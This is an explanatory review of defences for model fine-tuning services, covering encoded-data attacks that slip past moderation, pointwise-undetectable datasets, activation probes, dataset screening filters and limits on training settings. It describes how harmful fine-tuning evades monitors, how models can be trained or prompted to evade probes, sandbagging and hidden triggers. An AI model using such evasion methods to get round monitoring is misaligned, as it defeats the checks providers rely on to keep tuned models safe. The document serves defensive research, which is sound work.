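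They argue that a filter can't reject such an example without also rejecting honest customers who send the same kind of thing. The difference between the mix of examples that honest customers send and the mix that an abuser sends can be measured on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). By basic statistics, the detection rate of any filter that looks at one example at a time can exceed its false positive rate by at most this difference. If the two mixes are identical, a filter that wrongly flags 0.5% of honest examples will catch 0.5% of the abuser's. It will raise about five flags in a file of 1,000 examples whether the file comes from an honest customer or an abuser, so a limit on the number of flags doesn't help.

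The argument depends on two assumptions about ordinary use:

- Providers allow some requests that contain harmful text, as long as the request itself is legitimate. Translating a threat or classifying it as abusive are examples.
- A model's normal answers vary, so a reviewer would find many different answers unremarkable.

A provider can hardly remove the variation, since it is part of how language models write. Banning harmful text from training files would shut out customers who are building moderation tools, and it would not be enough. When the researchers left all harmful text out of their training data, the tuned models still answered between 69% and 98% of the harmful test questions correctly before any monitoring.

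The argument is weaker for requests that honest customers could send but rarely need to, because a provider can refuse them and inconvenience very few people. The statistical limit is tight only where the abuser imitates something common.

Davies and colleagues tested the idea on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which accepted their data. They also built two monitors, one for breaches of OpenAI's published rules and one for anything suspicious. With both running, GPT-4o models tuned this way still correctly answered 82% to 100% of harmful multiple-choice questions, compared with 16% to 34% for two older methods that rely on encoded text. The experiments cover only multiple-choice questions, and the researchers do not consider their method the most practical one for a real abuser.

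The argument does not cover checks on a whole dataset, tests of the tuned model, or monitoring of many conversations together. The retailer's 500 replies show why such checks can work, since anyone who read them all would notice that none recommends a repair. The final version of *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* recommends research on "multi-point defences" of this kind.

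Looking for patterns across examples may fail, because a file may hold thousands of unrelated examples with the suspicious pattern spread thinly among them. Davies and colleagues also warn that this approach is expensive and tends to raise false alarms. Later sections cover methods that estimate a dataset's effect before training and audits that examine the model afterwards.

### Which of these can happen to an honest customer?

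Ordinary task data may be enough to weaken a model's refusals, so this can happen to any customer. If a support assistant answers questions about dishwashers well, the customer may have no reason to check whether it would now help with malware too. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a policy brief by the team behind the 2023 experiments, describes a hypothetical customer who tunes a model for a school app without realising that the training removed its safety measures. The brief recommends warning customers that a model's safeguards may not survive fine-tuning.

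Emergent misalignment looks much less likely to arise by accident. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on real human mistakes, including about 5,000 poor answers to maths questions and 6,000 pieces of software with security holes. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, but only after they became incoherent. In the models that stayed coherent, misalignment was below 1% and the malicious-character feature was barely active.

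Customers who fine-tune on answers from another AI model may face a higher risk of broad misalignment if that model is often wrong. The wrong answers that caused broad misalignment in these experiments also came from a model, but the researchers had asked it to be wrong. They did not test whether accidental errors have the same effect.

In the same study, harmless data worsened a fault that a model already had. A version of GPT-4o without safety training sometimes gave dangerous advice to people who asked about ordinary problems, and scored 7% on the misalignment test. Training it on harmless human-written data raised its score to as much as three times that, mostly because it gave such advice more often. The researchers don't know whether other slightly faulty models would behave the same way. If they do, a customer who keeps fine-tuning the same model could worsen a problem that nobody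 has noticed.

An honest customer could also pass on a hidden trait. Suppose the retailer uses its first tuned model to write several thousand extra replies, then trains a fresh copy of the same base model on them. If the first model had picked up a bad trait, the second might inherit it even if the retailer deleted every reply that looked wrong before training. This can happen only if the base model is prone to the effect, and the 2026 results suggest that some models are not.

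Egler and colleagues consider subliminal learning a less likely route for attackers too, because an attacker may need a misaligned teacher model with the same architecture as the provider's.

A customer will not produce pointwise-undetectable data, in which each example looks harmless on its own, by chance, because making it takes planning and its author has to know how to use the model afterwards. Trying to filter it one example at a time would still harm honest customers, because their own files contain the same kinds of example.

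## Can moderation catch harmful training data that has been encoded?

Data moderation also fails when the classifier cannot decode the text. A customer can teach a model an encoding and then supply harmful examples written in it, which the classifier misclassifies as noise or ordinary prose. *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (Halawi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) first showed this with GPT-4 on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI's check flagged 99% of the paper's harmful examples in plain English and rejected the file, but it accepted the encoded data. The fine-tuned model complied with 99% of encoded harmful requests while still refusing all harmful requests in plain English.

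### A benchmark for encoded harm

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* introduces the Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness benchmark (CIFR), a collection of fine-tuned models for comparing ways to detect encoded harm. It includes both harmless and harmful models, so it can also be used to measure false alarms.

The six main harmless fine-tunes cover general conversation, questions about proteins, and knowledge from a stronger model or an exam benchmark. The seven harmful fine-tunes each teach a different encoding. Five turn text into visible gibberish, and two make it read as ordinary prose. The researchers tested the harmful models on encoded requests from AdvBench, a public list of harmful instructions.

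The researchers trained their own monitor on only four of the seven encodings and kept the other three for testing. Two of those three resemble encodings from the training set, and the third belongs to an unrelated family. None of the test requests appeared in the monitor's training data. All the models come from one base model, Llama 3.1 70B.

### Four monitors compared

The table shows the share of encoded harmful requests that each monitor caught.

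| Monitor | Five encodings that look like noise | Two encodings that read as prose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public moderation tool | 0% | 0% and 0.2% |
| Outside model told to watch for encodings | 100% | 45.8% and 80.7% |
| Tuned model judging itself | 99.7% to 99.9% | 87.4% and 88.5% |
| Probe on the tuned model's activations | 96.8% to 100% | 100% and 99.3% |

The moderation tool looks for harmful meaning in text it can read, so it caught almost nothing.

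The outside model was a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet from October 2024. Its instructions described hidden and encoded messages, gave examples, and told it to call anything doubtful unsafe. With those instructions it could flag gibberish without understanding it, which probably explains the perfect scores in the first column. In the 2024 experiment, GPT-4 was used as an ordinary judge of harm and flagged only 4.2% of the encoded harmful answers. When the encoded text read as prose, Claude missed a fifth of the requests in one encoding and more than half in the other.

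Outside models are getting better at breaking encodings. GPT-4 could not work out either of Halawi and colleagues' encodings, even from 25 examples, whereas Egler and colleagues' 2025 auditing agent worked out one of them from three. But *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) reports that as GPT-4.1 trained on more encoded examples, its lead over outside monitors in extracting information from its encoded text grew. This gap was smaller for monitors based on GPT-4.1 itself than for those based on the newer GPT-5. A provider might therefore do better to monitor with an untuned copy of the base model than with a stronger model from another family, though the cause of the difference is uncertain.

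A tuned model can read the encoding because the customer trained it to. In the 2024 experiment, the tuned model recognised 99.2% of its own encoded answers as harmful. CIFR did not design its harmful fine-tunes to corrupt the model's judgement, so the scores in the table show how well self-monitoring works without such sabotage.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter that, when added to a tuned model, makes it describe what it has learned. For nine models trained on encoded harmful data, a summary of the answers included the hidden behaviour among its five best guesses 57.8% of the time, and did so at least once for seven of the nine. The answers described complying with harmful requests but never mentioned the encoding. The adapter's own training included no encoded text.

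### How the probe works

CIFR's probe reads the tuned model's activations at one middle layer, after the model has processed the last token of the text. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. A provider could block requests that score above a threshold and send those in a band below it for review.

The model computes these activations anyway, so running a probe takes very little extra computation. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), He, Sel and colleagues built a probe with about 262,000 weights, compared with some 90 million for a classifier they made by adding an adapter to a language model. AI companies already use probes as safeguards, according to *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026).

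A probe can detect harmful content in an encoding it has never seen because the tuned model has to recover the meaning of a request before it can answer. *Trojan-Speak* (2026) shows this with a probe trained only on plain text. The probe did no better than guessing on a base model that could not read the encoding, but it could detect the harmful content once the model had learned the encoding. The probe's result for the same string can therefore differ between customers' models, depending on whether each model has learned the encoding.

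CIFR's researchers trained their probe on activations from all the training fine-tunes together, which covered four kinds of harmless data and four encodings. This pushes the probe to learn what the harmful cases have in common rather than the quirks of any one encoding. They found that a probe trained only on plain text did poorly on unfamiliar encodings. Adding one family of encodings to the training data improved it greatly, and each further family added a small improvement.

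He and colleagues got a different result. They trained their probe on plain text and applied it, unchanged, to versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had each learned one of five encodings. They measured how well its scores ranked harmful text above harmless text, where 0.5 is guessing. On encoded text, the probe scored about 0.6 before the model learned the encodings and almost 0.99 afterwards, close to its 0.999 on plain text.

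Differences between the two probes might explain this. He and colleagues read activations throughout the text and required agreement across several passages, while CIFR's probe reads them at a single position. The measures differ too. CIFR reports accuracy at a fixed threshold, which can fall sharply if fine-tuning shifts all the scores up or down, even when harmful requests still score higher than harmless ones. If that happened, a provider might only need to reset the threshold for each tuned model, without a collection of encoded examples.

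### What the probe's score leaves open

On CIFR's harmless fine-tunes, the probe was right at least 99.6% of the time, compared with 83% to 99.7% for the outside model. These figures include three harmless datasets the probe had not trained on, so it does not flag every fine-tuned model.

But every encoded request in CIFR is harmful, so a monitor that flagged all encoded text would get a perfect score. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) addresses the same gap in tests of whether models refuse encoded requests. It runs matched harmless and harmful items, both in plain text and encoded. Without harmless encoded text for comparison, the appliance retailer can't tell from CIFR's results whether a probe would flag a file full of model numbers and fault codes.

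The probe's harmful training examples all came from models that had been taught an encoding, and its harmless ones came from models tuned on ordinary data. The probe could therefore score well partly by detecting which group a model belonged to.

This has happened to other probes. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) describes a probe meant to catch sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs worse than it can. The probe also flagged 99.0% and 99.5% of the examples from two harmless adapters, because it had learned to detect fine-tuning. Training the probe against harmless adapters helped, but not reliably. On adapters from new training runs, its false positive rate reached 65.5%.

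*Trojan-Speak* compared harmful and harmless text about biology on the same tuned model, and its results suggest that probes can detect harm itself. It is unknown how much of CIFR's 97% to 100% comes from that ability.

Even a probe that detects harm may be responding partly to alarming words. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested probes on harmless requests that sound harmful, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the requests. A provider that relied on such a probe would wrongly flag some harmless data from customers in security, medicine or content moderation.

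### When training changes what the probe reads

A probe depends on harmful requests producing similar activations before and after the customer's training, but ordinary training may change those activations. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that fine-tuning often made existing probes unreliable, while compressing a model's weights mostly did not. Realigning the activations, which required no labelled examples, fixed every case that needed repair. Duan recommends rechecking probes after fine-tuning by default.

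Tsatsos found less damage when he trained probes on four base models and applied them to later models that developers had made from each one. The direction that separates safe from unsafe requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the probes' scores fell by at most 0.015 on a scale from 0.5 to 1. However, those developers weren't trying to defeat a probe, as a malicious customer would be.

CIFR's researchers did not test their probe against customers who adapt to it. Later evidence is mixed. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* cites work in which researchers fine-tuned models to evade probes, and reports that some models can evade simple probes when prompted to, without extra training. In *Trojan-Speak*, several attempts to train a model to evade the probe did not meaningfully reduce detection. One possible reason for the difference is that researchers who run the whole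 training process can optimise against a probe directly, while customers of a typical hosted service can only upload examples. Giving customers more control over training might therefore make probes easier to evade.

CIFR's researchers also looked for other directions in the activations that indicate harm. They removed the direction their probe had used, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this 500 times. The first 100 probes made no mistakes, and later probes did better than chance until roughly the 300th. This redundancy should make the signal hard to erase completely. But a single probe uses only one of these many directions, so it could miss harmful requests that show up in the others.

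The researchers tested only seven encodings and one base model. They did not test their probe on the multiple-choice method of Davies and colleagues, which hides information in harmless variations in the wording of the answers.

### Why larger models are more exposed

A customer can misuse an encoding only if the model can reason in it. CIFR's researchers fine-tuned Llama models of several sizes on an encoding and tested them on exam questions in both encoded and plain text. The 8-billion-parameter model did badly on the encoded questions, but the gap between encoded and plain performance shrank as the models grew. Halawi and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in OpenAI's models. After training, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored close to chance on encoded questions, while GPT-4 kept much of its ability.

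Small models are therefore protected partly because they cannot use some encodings well, and this protection disappears as models improve. Llama 3.1 70B dates from 2024, and customers can now tune much stronger models. The researchers dropped two more secure encodings from CIFR because the model could not produce harmful answers in them, but they expect future models to learn such encodings. A provider should repeat the test on each new base model before offering it for fine-tuning.

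Small models are not entirely safe either. The Llama 3.1 8B models that He and colleagues tuned understood encoded requests well enough for a probe to detect the harm, although understanding a request takes less skill than answering it well.

### Signs of encoding in the training file

Providers would rather find encoded data before training on it. In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) propose a check that uses very little compute. It measures the average number of characters per token, the pieces into which a model splits text. Common words usually get a token of their own, but encoded text breaks into many short fragments. In their example, a 613-character passage takes 128 tokens in plain English (4.8 characters per token) and 294 once encoded (2.1 characters per token). For GPT-4o, they flag text that averages below 2.92.

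In a test on about 20,000 prompts and five encoded versions of each, the check distinguished encoded from plain text with more than 99% accuracy for every encoding, using the tokenizers of four models. Even if all its errors had been false alarms, it would have flagged fewer than 2% of the plain prompts. Perplexity, a more common measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model, did not clearly separate the two groups.

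A check that flags text with few characters per token would also flag languages such as Chinese and Arabic, so it needs a second step to recognise them. It would probably flag part numbers, protein sequences and some computer code too. If a high share of the examples in a file are flagged, the provider could ask the customer what the data is instead of rejecting the file.

Encoded text that reads as ordinary prose would probably pass moderation. In CIFR, the outside model and the self-judging model also did worst on these encodings. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) studied a related problem, models trained to leak secrets through normal-looking replies. Perplexity and the overall shift in a model's output can both stay within the range that harmless fine-tuning produces. However, probes on the later layers recovered the secret with up to 33% higher accuracy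 from the tuned models than from the base models.

For encodings of this sort, a provider may learn more from the tuned model's activations than from the file. It could train the model, run the customer's examples through it, and read the activations with a probe before releasing the model. It would have to complete a training run even for the files it rejects. The CIFR paper mentions that a provider could use probe scores to reject whole datasets, but the probe was tested only on requests to finished models.

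## Can a provider predict what a dataset will do to safety?

Data moderation misses training examples that look harmless and examples that the classifier cannot read. A provider could instead estimate how training on a file would change the model. Researchers have tried comparing each example with known harmful and safe ones, measuring how far it pushes the model towards a trait, and training briefly on the data to see how the model changes.

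### Comparing examples with known harm

For each example, the training program computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight that tells it how to adjust that weight to fit the example better. If two examples have similar gradients, training on one also teaches the model some of the other. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, used this to find the examples in ordinary datasets that do most to weaken refusals. After one small training step on example A, the model's fit to example B improves by roughly this amount:

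improvement on B ≈ learning rate × (gradient of A · gradient of B)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. If B is a harmful answer and the total is large and positive, training on A makes the harmful answer more likely.

The researchers used ten harmful requests as a reference set, each with a harmful answer and a safe one. They scored every training example like this:

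score = similarity to the harmful answers − similarity to the safe answers

If one of the appliance retailer's replies has a similarity of 0.6 to the harmful answers and 0.1 to the safe ones, its score is 0.5, and a provider that flags anything above zero would flag it. A reply with similarities of 0.2 and 0.5 scores −0.3 and passes. Real similarities are much closer to zero. The researchers measured an average similarity to harmful answers of about 0.05 for harmless examples written as lists and about −0.04 for random examples.

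To test the score, they trained Llama 2 7B Chat on the 100 highest-scoring examples in Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and then sent it 520 harmful requests. The model gave harmful answers to 67% of them, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples and 66% after training on 100 openly harmful ones. After training on the 100 lowest-scoring examples, the figure was 4%. Subtracting the similarity to safe answers was essential. When the researchers ranked examples by similarity to harmful answers alone, training on the lowest-ranked examples led to more harmful answers (53%) than training on the highest-ranked (47%).

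Gradients take a lot of computation, so the researchers also tried comparing the model's activations. This worked slightly better on Alpaca but ranked a set of school maths problems in the wrong order. Training on the 100 problems it rated most dangerous led to harmful answers 18% of the time, compared with 47% for the 100 it rated least dangerous. The gradient score ranked the same problems correctly, at 53% and 19%. However, the problems the gradient score rated least dangerous seemed to teach the model less maths, raising its test accuracy from 18.4% to 19.2%, while random problems raised it to 21.0%. That gap is about as large as the variation between runs, so the experiment does not show how much useful training a customer would lose.

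Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, made the activation method more reliable by reading only the layer that most affects refusals. Their method, LARF, finds that layer by slightly strengthening and weakening each layer and measuring how the number of refusals changes. It then applies the same subtraction at that layer: similarity to harmful examples minus similarity to safe ones.

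They also used LARF to filter the kinds of data that a customer might upload. For Llama 3 8B trained on programming tasks, the share of harmful answers was 22% with LARF and 28% with random selection. The difference was under one percentage point for medical questions (28.8% against 29.3%) and maths (18.0% against 18.8%). Accuracy on the tasks stayed within one percentage point of random selection.

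### Measuring a trait inside the model

A trait such as willingness to comply can correspond to a direction in a model's activations. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found this direction using 100 harmful requests, each paired with an answer that complied and an answer that refused. The paper subtracted the average activations for the refusals from the average for the complying answers. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but its activations had moved along this direction towards complying.

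DataShield scores each uploaded example by how far it would move the model the same way:

shift = (h(uploaded answer) − h(model's own answer)) · v

Here h is the average activation over the words of an answer, and v is the compliance direction, scaled to length one. The model's own answer matters because a helpful model already complies with nearly every harmless question. To use invented numbers, if the retailer's reply measures 1.8 along the direction and the model's own reply measures 1.7, the example teaches little new compliance. If the model's own reply measures 0.4, the shift is 1.4 and the example looks risky. Having the model answer every question would be slow, so DataShield estimates the measurement for the model's own reply from the activations at the end of the question.

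*Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Choi, Du and Li, 2024) finds the direction along which the examples in a file differ most and flags those that lie far out along it. The method needs no harmful reference examples, but it assumes that harmful examples are the unusual ones. Choi, Du and Li tested it on 3,000 question-and-answer pairs, of which between 10% and 30% were harmful. With 30% harmful data, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers 40.9% of the time after training on the whole file and 29.6% after filtering. Randomly removing the same number of examples gave 37.5%.

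The detector behind that improvement was weak. At its best setting it caught 59% of the harmful examples, and only 54% of the examples it flagged were harmful. In a file with 900 harmful pairs and 2,100 harmless ones, it would catch about 530 harmful pairs and throw away about 450 harmless ones. Even so, it did slightly better than removing every pair labelled harmful, which gave 32.0%, perhaps because some pairs labelled harmless also damage safety. In a real customer's file, the examples may differ most by subject, so the method might separate the retailer's replies about ovens from those about dishwashers instead of separating harmful examples from harmless ones.

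Other directions represent personality traits. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced these as "persona vectors" in 2025. They found that models that moved further along a vector during fine-tuning tended to show the trait more strongly afterwards, and proposed measuring training data against the vectors to flag suspicious datasets in advance. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowingly Wrong*, using data with no harmful content. They trained Qwen3.6 27B on wrong answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sport, at five levels of wrongness. In maths, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. Before training, the data's scores on the vectors for dishonesty, overconfidence and manipulativeness rose with the level of wrongness, so the scores put the datasets within each subject in roughly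 the right order.

The vectors did worse on a harder comparison. The researchers took 12 false claims about recent events and wrote two datasets for each, one telling the model to assert the claim and the other describing a world in which it was true. The first caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 claims, but the vectors gave both datasets similar scores. The scores reflected that the data was false, but not how much misalignment it would cause. Ordinary content filters missed nearly all of this data. Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any of these datasets and GPT-4o at most 1.2%, although both flagged at least 76% of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

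Misalignment depended on how strongly the model still believed the truth after training, which a provider cannot measure in advance. But in the experiment with five levels of wrongness, the base model's disbelief in the uploaded answers also predicted misalignment well, and a provider can measure that before training. This measure cannot distinguish a false claim from a true fact newer than the model's knowledge, so a file that correctly names a company's new chief executive could be flagged just like one full of errors.

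### How much harm a filter removes

Zhang and colleagues compared several filters on the same task. They drew 10,000 examples each from Alpaca and Dolly, removed the 20% that each filter scored as most dangerous, trained on the rest, and sent the tuned models a set of direct harmful requests. The table shows the share of answers that were harmful.

| Model and data | Before training | No filter | 2024 gradient filter | LARF | DataShield |
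|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 13% | 24% | 18% | 15% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11% | 62% | 52% | 40% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 10% | 62% | 60% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 13% | 79% | 79% | 63% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 11% | 81% | 72% | 50% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Dolly | 10% | 79% | 57% | 52% | 51% |

DataShield did best in every row, yet models trained on filtered Dolly data still gave harmful answers about half the time. Its scores did separate the more harmful examples from the less harmful ones. Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 91% of the requests after training on the 1,000 highest-scoring Dolly examples and to only 2% after training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of safety to the combined effect of all the examples, each of which makes the model slightly more likely to comply, so removing the worst fifth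 still leaves the effect of the other 8,000.

A content classifier's scores are also a poor guide to this kind of risk. After training on the 1,000 Dolly examples that Llama Guard rated least likely to be unsafe, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 67% of the requests.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, tested a gradient filter on a much larger scale, using the 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public training dataset. They compared each example with 43,469 unsafe answers and removed the most similar 20%. To limit computation, they used only the last four blocks of layers in a very small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, and compressed the gradients. They then trained four other models on the filtered data and attacked them with an automated method for getting past refusals. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

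| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | 20% removed by a model that reads the text | 2024 gradient filter | New gradient filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

The new filter beat a reviewing model that read every example and scored it for safety, so it found something that a reader of the text would miss. The reduction was modest, between 5 and 11 percentage points, and between 3 and 7 points against an attack that spreads a harmful request over a conversation. The 2024 filter barely beat no filtering on most of the models, although it had done well at picking out the 100 most damaging examples in Alpaca. Reddy and colleagues ran it on different data with a different reference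 set, so this was not an exact replication of the earlier test.

The models kept most of their abilities. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 67.5% on school maths with the filtered data and 68.5% with all of it. But removing more data did not always improve safety. On Llama 3.2 1B, the attack's success rate fell from 38% to 30% as the share removed rose to 20%, then returned to 39% at 40%. This may be partly because the filter also removes protective data. At the 20% setting, it removed 39% of a subset that includes refusals of harmful requests.

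Losing a fifth of the data matters little when there are 939,343 examples. But the retailer would lose 100 of its 500 replies, possibly including all those about gas ovens.

The filters also differ in which data they flag as risky. The filter from He and colleagues mostly flagged lists and maths, in proportions that depended on the harmful examples used for reference. DataShield found more risk in open-ended questions with long answers. The filter from Reddy and colleagues tended to flag simple programming tasks, arithmetic word problems, and records of failed attempts to run code, though they caution that these patterns may not be what causes the damage. One filter could rate the retailer's numbered repair steps as high-risk and another as low-risk, and the provider would struggle to explain either result.

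### Training briefly to see what happens

A provider could measure the effect instead of estimating it by briefly training a copy of the model on the data, asking the copy harmful questions, and counting the refusals. If the copy has become much less safe, the provider can stop before paying for the full run.

Damage can appear early enough in training for a short trial run to reveal it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that a model given narrow harmful training gave misaligned answers 30.0% of the time a quarter of the way through its single pass over the data, and 27.7% of the time at the end. If a customer orders three passes, a trial of that length would use a twelfth of the full computation. A file with only a few bad examples would probably take longer to do visible damage.

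Results from small training runs also vary widely. He et al. repeated one of their experiments with 100 Dolly examples five times and got harmful answers 53% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. A provider that ran the trial once could easily get a figure far from the average, so it might need several runs for each job.

To save money, a provider might train on only a sample of the file. If 20 of 500 examples are harmful and the provider trains on a random 50, the sample would include two harmful examples on average, and about one time in eight it would include none.

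Reading the trial model's activations could reveal damage that its answers do not yet show. Wang and colleagues found that the change in GPT-4o's malicious-character feature separated all their misaligned models from the aligned ones, and that measuring the most important features on a single prompt could do the same. The malicious-character feature also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks but scored 0% on the misalignment test. A provider could therefore learn more from a trial by checking a few known warning signs inside the model, which would take very little extra computation. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) applies a similar idea throughout training, measuring a fixed set of traits at each saved checkpoint to detect misalignment before the run ends.

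Whether a provider detects misalignment also depends on its test questions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured the distance between each test question and the training data in the base model's activations. In all twelve settings, the closer questions were more likely to get misaligned answers after training. A provider can measure this distance before training, so it could supplement its standard questions with ones that resemble the customer's data. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues cite work in which misalignment survived only on prompts that resembled the training data, where a general test would miss it.

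### Data these methods would miss

A hidden trigger is a word or topic that makes a tuned model misbehave, though the model otherwise acts normally. A trial run would miss the misbehavior unless a test question happened to contain the trigger. Reddy and colleagues mention gradient filters built for this problem, but these look for an explicit trigger with a fixed response, and a trigger can be as broad as a topic of conversation.

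Small amounts of harmful data affect the methods differently. Gradient and compliance scores are calculated separately for each example, so a harmful example scores the same in a large file as in a small one. A file's average score hides a small harmful share. If 2% of the examples have a shift of 1.4 and the rest have none, the average is 0.028. Choi and colleagues' method works only if harmful data is common enough to shape the file's main direction, and they did not test it below 10% harmful data.

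Pointwise-undetectable data should be especially hard for DataShield to detect. Davies and colleagues' definition requires every answer in such a dataset to be one the model was reasonably likely to give anyway. The gap between the uploaded answer and the model's own answer should therefore be close to zero, and so should the score. Encoded data would probably go undetected too, because the base model has not yet learned to read it. None of these studies tested its filter against someone trying to avoid it.

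For ordinary data that weakens refusals, damage scores for individual examples carry over reasonably well from one model to another. After fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples ranked most damaging using Llama 2 7B's activations, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers 57% of the time, compared with 26% after fine-tuning on random examples. For Gemma 7B, the figures were 49% and 34%. Reddy and colleagues used a 0.6-billion-weight model to build a filter that was useful for models more than ten times its size.

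Prediction fails in the one test of emergent misalignment from insecure code. Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients could distinguish 6,000 insecure programs from 6,000 secure ones by comparing them with a misaligned model's harmful answers. When the researchers computed the gradients on models that had already become misaligned, the scores were 0.865 for Mistral Small 24B and 0.604 for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the original models, the scores were 0.431 and 0.552. A provider deciding whether to accept a file has only the original model, so it would have to train on the file before it could check for this kind of damage.

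The damage also varies with the base model, as the first row of the DataShield table shows. The 2026 survey by Li and colleagues found that a defence's success depended on the model's design and existing safety training. A provider would have to recheck its screening method for each model it offers, which for DataShield and LARF includes finding the right layer.

### Cost, and whether anyone uses it

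Screening by gradients or activations takes little compute compared with model training. Reddy and colleagues scored all 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 0.03 chip-seconds per example. At that rate, the retailer's 500 replies would take about 16 seconds on one chip. LARF needed half an hour and 18.4 gigabytes of graphics memory to process Alpaca. These figures exclude the staff time needed to collect reference examples, set thresholds and handle appeals, which could easily cost more than the computing.

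The OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS and Google Cloud documents covered in earlier sections describe checks on content and on finished models, but not ways to estimate a dataset's effect in advance. A provider might make such estimates without announcing it, since an abuser who knew the method could use it to rank harmless-looking examples and upload those most damaging to safety.

Most of these screening experiments rank examples within one public dataset and remove a fixed share, so they do not establish a score above which a whole file is too dangerous to accept. A provider could set that threshold by scoring many past jobs and checking how safe the resulting models were. Until then, it could give the highest-scoring files a trial run or a longer test before deployment, so that an honest customer would face some delay instead of a rejection.

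## Does limiting customers' control over training protect safety?

How much a dataset weakens a model's safety depends partly on the training settings, some of which customers control. A provider could restrict those settings to prevent customers from training a model so aggressively that it loses its safety training. Experiments suggest that gentler settings reduce accidental damage, but people trying to remove a model's refusals have succeeded within the limits that services already impose.

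### What customers can set

Customers usually choose a base model, a training method, the number of epochs and the learning rate. Some services take the learning rate as a multiple of the provider's recommended rate. The table shows the supervised fine-tuning settings listed by OpenAI, Google Cloud and AWS's *Custom model hyperparameters*. It also includes Qwen Cloud, which tunes the Chinese Qwen models, for contrast.

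| Model | Epochs | Learning rate | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | automatic or a number, no range given | multiplier, automatic or a number, no range given | automatic or a number, no range given |
| Gemini | default depends on file size | multiplier, default 1 | not offered |
| Amazon Nova | 1 to 5, default 2 | 0.000001 to 0.0001, default 0.00001 | not offered |
| Claude 3 | 1 to 10, default 2 | multiplier, 0.1 to 2, default 1 | 4 to 256, default 32 |
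| Qwen | 1 to 200, default 3 | above 0, default 0.0001 | 8 to 1,024, default 16 |

Google also lets customers choose the adapter's size, which can be 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash on Google Cloud. A larger adapter has more weights to train, so it can learn more complex tasks but needs more data. Microsoft offers fewer settings when it runs the training than when customers supply their own machines, and describes this as a tradeoff for convenience.

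OpenAI customers can set a number called beta in preference fine-tuning. A higher beta increases the penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it was before this training. A provider might want to decide for itself how strongly training holds the model near its starting point.

OpenAI's minimum of ten training examples does not protect safety, since ten harmful examples can undo most of a model's refusals. The minimum is also low for quality, as OpenAI sees improvements at 50 to 100 examples and suggests starting with 50.

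Limits on a single job also don't cap the total amount of training. Google Cloud's *Use continuous tuning for Gemini models* describes how to start a new job from a tuned model, or from one of its checkpoints, with a new number of epochs and learning rate. To cap the total, a provider would have to add up the training across every job in a model's history.

### How settings move a model away from its safety training

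Two pieces of arithmetic explain why the settings matter:

change in the weights per update ≈ learning rate × gradient

number of updates ≈ epochs × examples ÷ batch size

If the appliance retailer tunes Claude 3 on its 500 examples with the default batch size of 32, the program makes 16 updates per epoch, or 32 over the default two epochs. With the smallest batch and the most epochs AWS allows, it makes 1,250 updates, and the customer can also double the learning rate. With all these changes, the weights would move about 78 times as far if every update pushed them in the same direction. Real updates partly cancel out, so the actual difference would be smaller, but AWS's range still allows very different amounts of training.

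How far fine-tuning moves a model's weights matters because a model seems to lose its refusals sooner than its usefulness. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) added increasing amounts of random noise to a Llama model's weights. The refusals disappeared at a noise level where the model's general ability was declining only slowly. They also found that models answered harmful requests more often the further fine-tuning had moved their weights.

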